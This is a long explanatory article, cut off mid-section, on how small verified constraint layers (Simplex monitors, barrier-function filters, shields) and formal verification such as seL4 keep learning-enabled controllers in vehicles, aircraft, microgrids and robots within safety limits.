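# Can formal verification and hardware redundancy assure safety constraints in learning-enabled control?

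## What is a constraint layer, and what can go wrong with it?

A constraint layer is a small component that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks every command and replaces or alters those that would break a safety constraint, such as the rule that a vehicle must not hit what is in front of it. Engineers have worked for decades on such layers for human pilots and conventional software. They now also want them for controllers that contain neural networks, because nobody has a dependable way to show that a large network will always behave safely. They hope the layer is small enough to get right. They could then prove mathematically that its software is correct, run it on three processors instead of one, and leave the network unproved. Whether that is enough depends on which failures one expects, because a proof and spare processors protect against different ones.

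### The control loop, and what learning does to it

Most automatic machines run on a feedback loop. Sensors measure the machine's state, for instance its position and speed, and a controller computes a command from the measurements. Actuators, such as motors and brakes, carry out the command, which changes the machine's state, and the loop repeats many times a second. Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft or a robot arm.

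In a conventional controller, a person writes the rule that turns measurements into commands. A learning-enabled controller learns at least part of its behaviour from data. A training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the errors rarely fall to zero, and even zero error on the examples would not guarantee correct behaviour on new inputs. The examples replace a written description of what the component should do, and they always leave gaps because nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan.

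This undermines the usual ways of establishing trust in software. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They trace each piece of code to a requirement, write tests from the requirements, and then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests have executed. Code that no test has executed may contain a function that nobody asked for. These checks reveal little about a learned component. Cofer (2020), writing for the aerospace company Collins, observed in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that none of such a component's source code traces to design intent. A single test also executes nearly all of the code that runs a network, because that code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition.

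*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European study of neural networks in aviation on the same point: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The link is statistical because training only makes the required behaviour likely. A network whose parameters are fixed will still normally return the same output for the same input.

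Researchers have tried to adapt coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test inputs were enough for 100 per cent neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, so full coverage is weak evidence of thorough testing. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) attributes the failure to an assumption from ordinary software testing that inputs which exercise the same code are alike. Adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake, violate this assumption. Running more tests does not solve the problem either, because no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a very large range of inputs (Christensen, Stefani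 and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

The National Academies consider a 5 per cent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and contrast it with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems must reach. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is per picture and aviation states the second per hour of flight. The gap is wider when both are measured per hour, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second would, at 5 per cent, misread about 1,800 an hour. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but nobody can say in advance which ones would not be.

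### A vehicle with a braking layer

Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a delivery vehicle. A braking layer, which is a short program on its own small processor, sits between the network and the vehicle's motor and brakes. It receives the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, the vehicle's speed, and the network's latest command. It calculates the position and speed the vehicle would reach if it obeyed that command until the next cycle, then checks whether full braking from that point would still stop the vehicle short of the obstacle. If it would, the layer passes the command through unchanged; otherwise, it discards the command and brakes.

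The calculation uses nothing from inside the network, so it is the same for a good network and a terrible one.

It matters that the check concerns stopping in time and not merely whether a collision has happened yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, and no controller can save it. So the safety constraint on the delivery vehicle has to be the stronger one, that it can still stop short of the obstacle. The safe set is the set of all states of the plant in which the safety constraint holds. Here a state is a pair of numbers, distance and speed, and the layer's whole task is to keep the vehicle inside that set. (Hobbs and colleagues keep a separate name, the constraint set, for states in which nothing has gone wrong so far.)

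These devices have several names in the literature. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "shield" for a device that rejects or replaces an unsafe command, "safety filter" for one that changes the command as little as it can, and "runtime assurance" for monitoring the learned controller and switching to a trusted backup. The braking layer resembles the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified main controller with a trusted backup and a switch. Other layers use a control barrier function, a mathematical function of the plant's state that yields a limit on the commands they may let through.

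Some constraint layers are already in service. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The "unverified controller" here was the pilot, and the system worked without any model of what was wrong with him. Cofer describes a demonstration with a learned component, a network that steered a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line from camera images. The engineers deliberately trained it only on morning images, and when they ran it at four in the afternoon, the monitors around it intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

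For Hobbs and colleagues, much of the appeal of a constraint layer is that it saves engineers work. Checking the layer gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to check it again for each new version of that controller. They acknowledge that a layer also adds parts that can fail, more testing, and more places for an attacker to get in, and they advise against one wherever a simple controller would do the whole job.

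Cofer raises the more difficult question of whether anyone can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network they guard. This is clearly possible for braking in front of a stationary obstacle. But a layer that had to recognise pedestrians in a camera image would probably need its own neural network, which would raise the same verification problem.

### Proof and redundancy

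Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" Engineers could add a second layer to watch the braking layer, and a third to watch the second, but each new layer would need its own checker. The alternative is to make one layer trustworthy enough that it needs no checker, and engineers have two main tools for doing this.

The braking layer's program is firmware, low-level software that a device stores and runs directly on its hardware. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of how the system must behave. For the braking layer, the specification might be that, whatever numbers arrive, the program never lets through a command after which full braking would come too late. A proof covers all possible inputs, while testing tries only some, which makes a small program an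 attractive target for verification. Engineers have verified much larger programs, and the best-known example is the operating-system kernel seL4.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but that conclusion holds only if certain things outside the proof also work correctly. Together these are called the trusted computing base. For the braking layer, they include the processor and the software that checked the proof. If the proof is about the source code, they also include the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions.

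Redundancy means including more copies of a part than the job needs, so that the job still gets done when one fails. In triple modular redundancy (TMR), three copies of a module do the same computation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. The scheme works as long as the copies fail separately. A common-cause failure, in which several copies fail for the same reason, defeats it.

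How much a machine needs redundancy depends on whether it can stop safely. If the braking layer's processor fails, a sensible design leaves the brakes on, so the vehicle is unusable but harmless. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is freedom from errors and failures, from safety, which is freedom from harm. An aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-air, so its safety depends much more on its reliability.

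### Five threats

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the field its standard vocabulary for faults. It sorts them into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults in hardware, and interaction faults that come from outside. A finer division is more useful for a constraint layer, because the faults that proof and voting can each address don't match those groups.

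A design error is a mistake that people build in. For example, a programmer might reserve too little memory for the speed, so that above a certain value the number wraps round to zero and the braking layer treats a fast vehicle as parked. A proof can rule out any such mismatch between program and specification, but a majority vote among three copies of the program cannot, because all three make the same error. The specification can also be wrong. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse a checker that meets its specification but wrongly admits any given unsafe command 5 per cent of the time. Many planners try again after a rejection. If the errors are independent, a planner that submits ten unsafe commands in turn gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. With fifty commands, the probability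 is 92 per cent.

Random hardware faults can occur without any human error. An energetic particle can flip a bit in a chip (a single-event upset), which could change a stored speed of 20 metres per second to 4. A majority vote can mask a fault in one of several redundant copies, but a proof about the firmware relies on the assumption that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes.

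Deliberate tampering differs from both because somebody chooses what goes wrong. An intruder might load altered firmware through a service port. Random faults rarely affect two processors in the same way at the same moment, but an intruder who finds a way into one copy can use it on the other two. A proof can rule out many of the programming errors that intruders exploit, and voting helps only while the intruder controls no more than one copy.

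The layer can also compute correctly from false information. For example, the distance sensor may miss a dark object at night, or the vehicle may need three times the stopping distance that the program allows for because the road is icy. This can happen without any broken part, and the car industry covers it in a separate standard, ISO 21448, alongside the older ones for malfunctions. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that the layer and the network it guards can fail together if both read the same corrupted camera stream. Neither formal verification nor hardware redundancy addresses this threat by itself, although a vote among independent sensors can override a single bad one.

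The last of the five things that can go wrong is change after deployment. The vehicle's network may be retrained, its firmware patched or its load increased, and its brake pads wear. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that a change to the learned policy, the monitor or the backup controller calls for a joint check of detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible, and that the physical assumptions must be monitored too. A proof still holds for the exact firmware it covered, and voting still masks single hardware faults, but neither can detect that the brakes no longer match the program's parameters.

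### Guarantee and assurance

People often use these two words interchangeably, which causes much confusion about verified systems. A guarantee is a statement that is true whenever its assumptions hold. For the braking layer, it might be that the vehicle stops in time if the obstacle stands still, the distance reading is accurate to within a stated margin, the brakes deliver at least a stated force, and the processor executes the firmware as written. If wet leaves on the road reduce the braking force below the stated minimum, the guarantee is still true but does not apply.

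Assurance here means justified confidence that the assumptions hold. The US standards institute NIST defines it more broadly, as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. For the delivery vehicle, the grounds would be brake tests, calibration records for the distance sensor and a service history. Unlike a mathematical proof, such evidence can be stronger or weaker, and it goes out of date.

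Wan and colleagues bound the probability that a plant behind a gate of this kind ever violates its constraint during a run. The bound is the same for any controller, even one built to cause harm, which formalizes the promise that engineers may retrain the network without redoing the safety argument. The theorem has three assumptions. First, the gate's set of permitted commands must, with high probability, contain no unsafe one, even though the gate has only imperfect information about the plant's state. Second, the fallback must have been certified at design time to work. Third, the controller must have no other route to the actuators. A forgotten diagnostic cable from the network's computer to the motor would break the third assumption and leave the vehicle unprotected, and finding it would take a physical inspection.

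Engineers manage such dependencies with assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees something about its output under stated assumptions about its input. The braking layer relies on the distance sensor's guarantee of accuracy, and the vehicle as a whole relies on the braking layer's guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that even a formally verified property of a neural network gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around it. The contracts ultimately rest on facts that no component can guarantee, such as a tyre's grip on a particular road, and verifying the firmware again with a better tool would not tell engineers anything more about that grip.

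## How can a simple layer keep an unverified controller safe?

If the tyres grip, the distance sensor is accurate and the processor runs its program as written, a small program can stop the delivery vehicle from hitting a stationary obstacle whatever the network commands. School mechanics is enough to show why. It is harder to find an equally short argument for systems that braking does not bring to rest.

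### Switching to a backup

A Simplex architecture has a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor. The main controller does the job but is unverified. The backup is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the plant safe. The monitor reads the plant's state once every control period and connects one of the two controllers to the actuators. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used this arrangement to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machine was running. Zheng and colleagues consider it fundamental to the design that the backup does not have to match the main controller's abilities. On the delivery vehicle, the backup only applies the brakes.

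The monitor must switch to the backup before the main controller does anything dangerous, because the backup may be unable to correct it afterwards. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. The monitor has to switch if one more period under the main controller could make the plant unsafe at any point or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end. A plant that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe, because the monitor allows another period only if the plant will stay safe throughout and end in a recoverable state, and otherwise the backup takes over while the plant is still recoverable.

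For the vehicle, let v be the speed, T the control period, a the greatest acceleration the motor can produce and b the deceleration the brakes are guaranteed to deliver. The worst the network can do in one period is to accelerate as hard as the motor allows. The vehicle then travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT. Braking to a halt from a speed w takes a distance of w²/(2b). The monitor may therefore allow another period only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

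d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), T = 0.1 s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the three terms are 2 m, 1.5 cm and 34.3 m, or about 36.4 m in total. The monitor brakes at any shorter distance.

A monitor would be unsafe if it compared the distance to the obstacle only with the vehicle's current stopping distance, 33.3 m, because the vehicle can accelerate before the next check. Suppose the obstacle is 33.4 m away at one check, and the network then accelerates. One period later the obstacle is 31.4 m away and the vehicle, now at 20.3 m/s, needs 34.3 m to stop. Even if it brakes then, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The correct rule requires three more metres because the monitor checks ten times a second instead of continuously. With one check a second the required distance would be 65.6 m, and with a hundred it would be 33.6 m.

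This derivation does not depend on how the network works. The only quantity that concerns the network's behaviour is a, which is a property of the motor. Even a badly trained network, or one controlled by an attacker, cannot accelerate the vehicle harder than the motor can.

Engineers can make the rule less strict by having the monitor read each command before passing it on, as the braking layer does. The commanded acceleration then replaces a in the formula. If the command is to hold a steady speed, the required distance falls to 35.3 m. With the obstacle 36 m away, the worst-case monitor would brake, while one that reads commands would let the vehicle continue for another period. The second monitor also relies on the motor delivering the commanded acceleration and no more.

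### A machine-checked model of the architecture

Arguments like this one are short, but people still get them wrong, usually in the timing. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, built a general model of Simplex in PVS, a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks every step. They wrote the model as a hybrid program, a notation that mixes the discrete steps of software with the continuous motion of a plant:

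((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

Here α is the main controller with the plant, β is the backup with the plant, and M is the condition under which the main controller may run. The question mark stands for a test, ∪ for a choice, and the star for any number of repetitions. The m around α means that at most time τ may pass before the monitor tests M again. The system repeatedly tests M, runs the main controller for at most τ if M holds, and otherwise runs the backup.

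Slagel and colleagues proved a rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller claims. It uses a handover condition, G, that describes the states from which the backup can cope. The designer has to show that

- the system starts safe, with M or G true;
- every monitored run of the main controller stays safe and ends with M or G true;
- the backup, starting from any state in which G holds, stays safe for as long as it runs.

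For the delivery vehicle, G would be d ≥ v²/(2b) and M would be the longer inequality. Slagel and colleagues proved the rule once for every possible α, so the main controller can remain a black box. In their example, a vehicle starts from rest and drives towards a wall. Their only assumption about its main controller is that it limits acceleration to A, and the brakes also decelerate the vehicle at A.

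Trying to prove this example safe revealed a new requirement, a maximum time between checks. This limit is √(L/A), where L is the distance from the start to the line the vehicle must not cross and A is the vehicle's maximum rate of acceleration and braking. If L is 24 m and A is 6 m/s², the limit is 2 s. A vehicle that accelerates fully for 2 s covers 12 m and reaches 12 m/s, and then needs exactly the remaining 12 m to stop.

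In this first model the backup could keep control indefinitely. A follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, adds a condition for switching back to the main controller. The designer must then prove a fourth claim, that M already holds when the main controller returns. The team applied the framework to small unmanned aircraft. In one case a drone follows another, and both fly at speeds between a known minimum and maximum. The proof required the monitor to check at least once in the time the follower would need to brake from the maximum speed to the minimum, which is 2.5 s for speeds of 15 and 5 m/s and a deceleration of 4 m/s².

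These proofs are about a mathematical model of a monitor, so the code of a real monitor could still contain mistakes. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the many difficulties of putting such a system into an industrial product. The framework protects a designer against a plausible switching rule that fails between two samples.

### Adjusting commands instead of switching

Switching is abrupt because the vehicle drives normally until the obstacle is 36.4 m away and then brakes with full force. Hobbs and colleagues state a more ambitious aim for a constraint layer, which is to keep the plant safe while changing the main controller's command as little as possible. A control barrier function makes this possible.

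Write the plant's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u is the command, f describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g describes the command's effect. A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. The layer permits only commands that satisfy

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h).

The left side is the rate at which h changes over time. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 (unrelated to NASA's α). Far inside the safe set, h is large, so the condition allows it to fall quickly. Near the edge, h can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all, so the plant cannot leave the safe set. The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

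Usually many commands satisfy the condition, and the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the command the main controller proposed. Because the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, for which fast standard solvers exist.

For the vehicle, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after full braking. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed grows at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. With α(h) = kh for some constant k, the condition becomes

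u ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

When the controller sets only one command, the nearest permitted value is the smaller of this limit and the network's command. The table gives the acceleration sent to the motor and brakes when the network outputs 3 m/s² at a speed of 20 m/s. Each row is a separate case.

| Distance to obstacle | Barrier filter, k = 1 per second | Barrier filter, k = 10 per second | Simplex switch |
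|---|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 43.3 m | −3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 36.3 m | −5.1 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| 35.3 m | −5.4 | 0 | −6.0 |
| 33.3 m | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

A small k makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large k delays the intervention and then requires hard braking. In the row for 36.3 m, the filter with k = 10 still allows full acceleration, and if the vehicle accelerates that way for a tenth of a second, h ends up about 2 cm below zero. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the layer enforces it continuously, so a layer that checks at intervals needs an additional margin for the time between checks. Leaving out this margin is the same omission that NASA's proofs revealed.

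The method also depends on finding a suitable h. If an engineer had chosen h = d, which looks natural, its rate of change would be −v. The command would not appear in the condition, so the layer would have nothing to adjust until it was too late. For complicated plants, finding h is hard even for computers. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) describe the search as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and say that solving the quadratic program in real time can strain a small processor. Some engineers combine barrier functions with other techniques. The drone safety software in Llanes and Coogan's *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability* uses them with reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the drone could reach.

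### Checking the backup's plan in operation

The Simplex architecture needs a backup controller proved safe in advance. Such a proof is easy for brakes but hard for a group of aircraft on crossing paths. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by having the monitor check the backup's plans while the system is running.

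In each period, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup appends further commands for reaching safety afterwards. The monitor simulates the whole sequence on a model of the plant. If the plant stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever, the monitor stores the sequence and sends its first command to the actuators. Otherwise, it discards the new sequence and sends the next command from the last sequence it stored.

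On the delivery vehicle, a typical sequence would be "hold this speed for one period, then brake fully until stationary". If the next proposal fails the simulation, the vehicle starts the braking that the monitor approved one period earlier. The plant therefore stays safe whatever either controller produces, as long as it starts with a safe sequence stored, the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, and the model is accurate. The monitor can also abandon a simulation that takes too long and use the stored plan.

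Mehmood and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of F-16 aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. Their backup was a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They used these networks with more than the usual two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Adding the monitor, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, increased the closest approach to 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, there were collisions without the monitor, but with it the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart by flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

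The drawback is that the monitor has grown from one inequality to a flight simulator, which is far harder to prove correct. It also has to be fast, because it makes a decision every two seconds. On a laptop, the software of Mehmood and colleagues simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, which is probably too little for a manoeuvre of this size. Faster code or more processors would help, and Mehmood and colleagues describe their method as turning a safety proof into a problem of computing speed.

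### Shields for discrete decisions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of issuing a continuous command that a layer could adjust. For these, engineers can build a shield that removes unsafe actions from the list before the controller chooses.

A warehouse robot in a corridor divided into cells can move zero, one or two cells per step, and its speed can change by only one between steps. If it has just moved two cells and no free cell remains ahead, it can't avoid a crash, because it must move at least one cell next. To find all such states, a program first marks the crashes, then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action leads to a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that leads to a marked state. A robot that moves one cell per step and has two free cells ahead may hold its speed or slow down, but it may not speed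 up, because moving two cells would leave no free cell ahead and make a crash unavoidable.

A shield can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "the gripper stays shut until the crate is on the shelf". Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "until" and "eventually". The shield tracks which events have occurred. Zheng and colleagues point to shields that enforce such rules during reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program can then experiment without making mistakes that would damage the robot.

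The elimination is exact, but it needs a finite model, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with a hundred values each give 10²⁰ combinations. The states of a continuous plant must first be rounded to a grid, and the shield must allow for the rounding error.

### Trials on a runway, a microgrid and a rover

The taxiing network that Collins Aerospace trained only on morning images had the simple task of estimating the centre line's position from a camera image. A comparable network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers, but it outputs only the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and its heading error. A monitor for such a network needs only a second estimate of the sideways distance, not a general ability to interpret images.

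Cofer describes three monitors that supplied that estimate. One calculated it from GPS velocity, another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third relied on inertial sensors when the other two were unavailable. A selector picked the monitor with the highest confidence at the time. Another program then issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard. The engineers generated both the selector and the command program from formal specifications, along with proofs of correctness.

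Collins Aerospace and its partners ran the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. They tested the network trained on morning images and another trained only on afternoon images, which they ran at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. This shows that the mechanism can work, but Cofer doesn't give the number of runs or the sideways distances, so we can't tell how often it would fail.

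Collins later put a similar arrangement around a network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a neural planner, a conventional backup planner and a selector that compares both planners' predicted paths with those of the other aircraft. The trials included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports a flight demonstration of run-time assurance for collision avoidance.

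Damare and colleagues used an industry-standard simulator to test a neural network in a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators. The neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels, with a conventional voltage controller as the backup. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. In the simplest configuration, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup.

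The monitor used a barrier certificate to decide when to switch. This is a function h like the one above, but proved only for the backup controller. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the value of h one period later if the network's command went through. It subtracted the prediction's largest possible error and switched to the backup if the result was zero or less. It also switched if the plant was so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not apply. The braking rule is a simple case of the same idea. It requires d − v²/(2b) to be non-negative one period ahead, and for the vehicle the prediction is exact.

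Damare and colleagues then attacked the network by searching for small changes to its input that would make it issue a dangerous command. They searched 100,000 starting states for each of three microgrid configurations and found eight, six and five cases, respectively. The network alone broke the voltage limit in all nineteen, and the monitor prevented every violation. The backup typically returned control to the network within 20 periods, or about 60 milliseconds.

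The nineteen cases illustrate a theorem that covers every command the network could give. Without the theorem, they would be thin evidence. The theorem assumes an exact model of the microgrid, but the voltages from Damare and colleagues' equations differed from the simulator's by 0.04 to 0.12 per cent on average. A later version of the study, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to approximate models whose error is within a known bound. The attacks were aimed at the network, so they did not test what happens when false measurements also reach the monitor.

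Nesti and colleagues worked with physical machines, using a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated parts) to run the neural network in one part and the monitor, the backup and the connections to the motors in another. Their first machine was a rod that a motorised arm keeps balanced upright. They calculated a region of states from which the backup could certainly restore balance, defined by xᵀPx < 1, where x is the machine's state and P is a fixed table of numbers. The monitor computes xᵀPx in less than half a microsecond. It switches to the backup when the value reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it has fallen to 0.1. When somebody pushed the rod hard and the network began to lose control, the monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance.

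However, this monitor tests the present state and not the state one period later, the same flaw as in the vehicle that stops three metres too late. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the look-ahead. They left it out because the processor had little time to spare, their region was a cautious underestimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they leave the safety claim resting on successful tests instead of a proof.

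Their second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor and measured distances with a laser scanner ten times a second. As it approached an obstacle, the safe side limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. The team chose the distance for each step by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the floor, and confirmed the distances by driving the rover at a wall at nearly 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speeds the network commanded. The safe side cut the excess speed in the bends, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

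Nesti and colleagues deliberately set the sideways distances shorter than proper caution required, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and more cautious limits would have stopped the rover constantly. They justified this by noting that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. But a Simplex argument should not depend on how the main controller behaves, and the speed limit no longer held under the simulated attack. The rover still came through the attack, but without the protection at its sides that the architecture is meant to provide.

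### Too much caution, or no safe action left

As the rover shows, people tend to loosen a constraint layer that is too cautious. This caution can come from assuming the worst possible command or poor physical conditions. If the engineers allow for brakes at half strength, the required distance at 20 m/s rises from 36.4 m to 70.7 m, and on a dry road the vehicle will brake much earlier than it needs to. A weak backup also adds caution, because a layer that can only brake treats a crash as unavoidable in situations where a swerve would still prevent it. The safe set that a particular backup can protect is often much smaller than the largest one any controller could achieve, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel.

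Damare and colleagues measured how early their monitor intervenes by replacing the network with a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched away from the dummy about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. It never switched during the ordinary runs with the trained network. Mehmood and colleagues found something similar with four F-16s. The original collision-avoidance networks sent the aircraft on wide detours and kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas the monitor let them pass at 1,600 feet, close to the required 1,500. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that a monitor never overrides a main controller whose commands are all recoverable, provided that the monitor accepts every safe plan and the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists.

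These results come from simulations with accurate models, where a monitor can use small margins. They show that the architecture does not force a layer to be over-cautious, but not how large the margins must be on a machine whose brakes and sensors vary from day to day. Better backups can recover some of the performance lost to large margins. Adhikary and Dey criticise existing designs for protecting only a small region and setting no deadline for recovery, and they propose a method that maximises that region and sets a deadline.

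A more serious objection is that sometimes no safe command exists. If a child steps out 10 m in front of the vehicle at 20 m/s, the layer will brake and the vehicle will still hit the child. Every theorem above assumes that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, and once the child steps out, it is no longer in one. A partial remedy is to treat the edge of the sensor's range as though an obstacle stood there. A vehicle that can detect obstacles up to 30 m away would then have to stay below about 18 m/s. This covers stationary objects that come into range, but not something that moves into the vehicle's path from behind a parked van.

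Filters that adjust commands can also fail when the optimisation has no solution, as Mehmood and colleagues point out. This typically happens when engineers combine constraints designed separately. Suppose fragile cargo rules out braking harder than 3 m/s². At 36.3 m the gentler filter in the table requires 5.1 m/s², so no command satisfies both rules, and the software must break one of them or stop running. Engineers can prevent this by building the lower braking limit into h from the beginning, but the vehicle will then slow down much earlier. Black-Box Simplex also avoids the problem, because its monitor always has a complete plan stored and never depends on finding a new one.

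That plan has to end in a safe state. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but an F-16 has to keep flying. In the simulation, the first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle indefinitely. The monitor accepted later plans if they ended with the aircraft nearly level and moving apart, because the aircraft could then fly straight without colliding. Real aircraft can't circle indefinitely because they run out of fuel, but Mehmood and colleagues suggest that circling could give a person time to intervene.

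## What does a proof about firmware establish?

The program that computes the delivery vehicle's braking rule can be wrong even when the rule is right. Suppose a programmer measures speed in centimetres per second and stores its square in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. A vehicle that could reach 20.3 m/s by the next check needs 34.3 m to stop. The square of 2,030 is 4,120,900, which does not fit. The processor keeps only the lowest 16 bits, leaving 57,668, and the program calculates a stopping distance of 48 cm. The program would still give the right answer in every test below 2.56 m/s, a jogging pace.

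A proof has to cover every speed, so anyone trying to prove this program correct would find the error. The seL4 kernel is the best-documented example of what else a proof can establish. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and keeps the other programs apart. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that this kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. It is small because its designers moved everything they could, even device drivers, into ordinary programs that run on top of it.

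### From the specification to the C code

Klein (2009) describes seL4 at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the abstract specification permits any program that is ready, or none. The executable specification requires a search through queues in order of priority, and the C code implements that search with pointers and arrays.

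The team proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the level above does not allow. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant of the same kind as NASA's PVS. Their proof uses a relation R, which pairs a state σ of the specification with a state s of the code that represents it. For every operation they showed that

if R(σ, s) holds and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

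If the code and the specification start in states related by R, their states remain related by R after any number of operations. In the braking program, R would require the stored square to equal the true square, and the proof would fail at the squaring step because the stored value is 57,668 and the true value is 4,120,900.

In Klein's model, programs running on the kernel can make any change to the memory they have access to. The theorem therefore covers both well-behaved and malicious programs, which matters if one of them is an unverified neural network.

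The programmers gave up some common features of C, including "goto" jumps and calls through function pointers, to make the proof feasible. They also designed the kernel to check for interrupts at only a few points. Firmware that ignores such restrictions would be much harder to verify, so engineers who want a proof should plan for it before they write the code.

Refinement cannot add a requirement that the specification lacks. The 2009 abstract specification always permits the kernel to run nothing, so a kernel that never ran the braking layer would satisfy it. Only the executable specification, which sets an order of priority, rules this out.

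### From the C code to the processor

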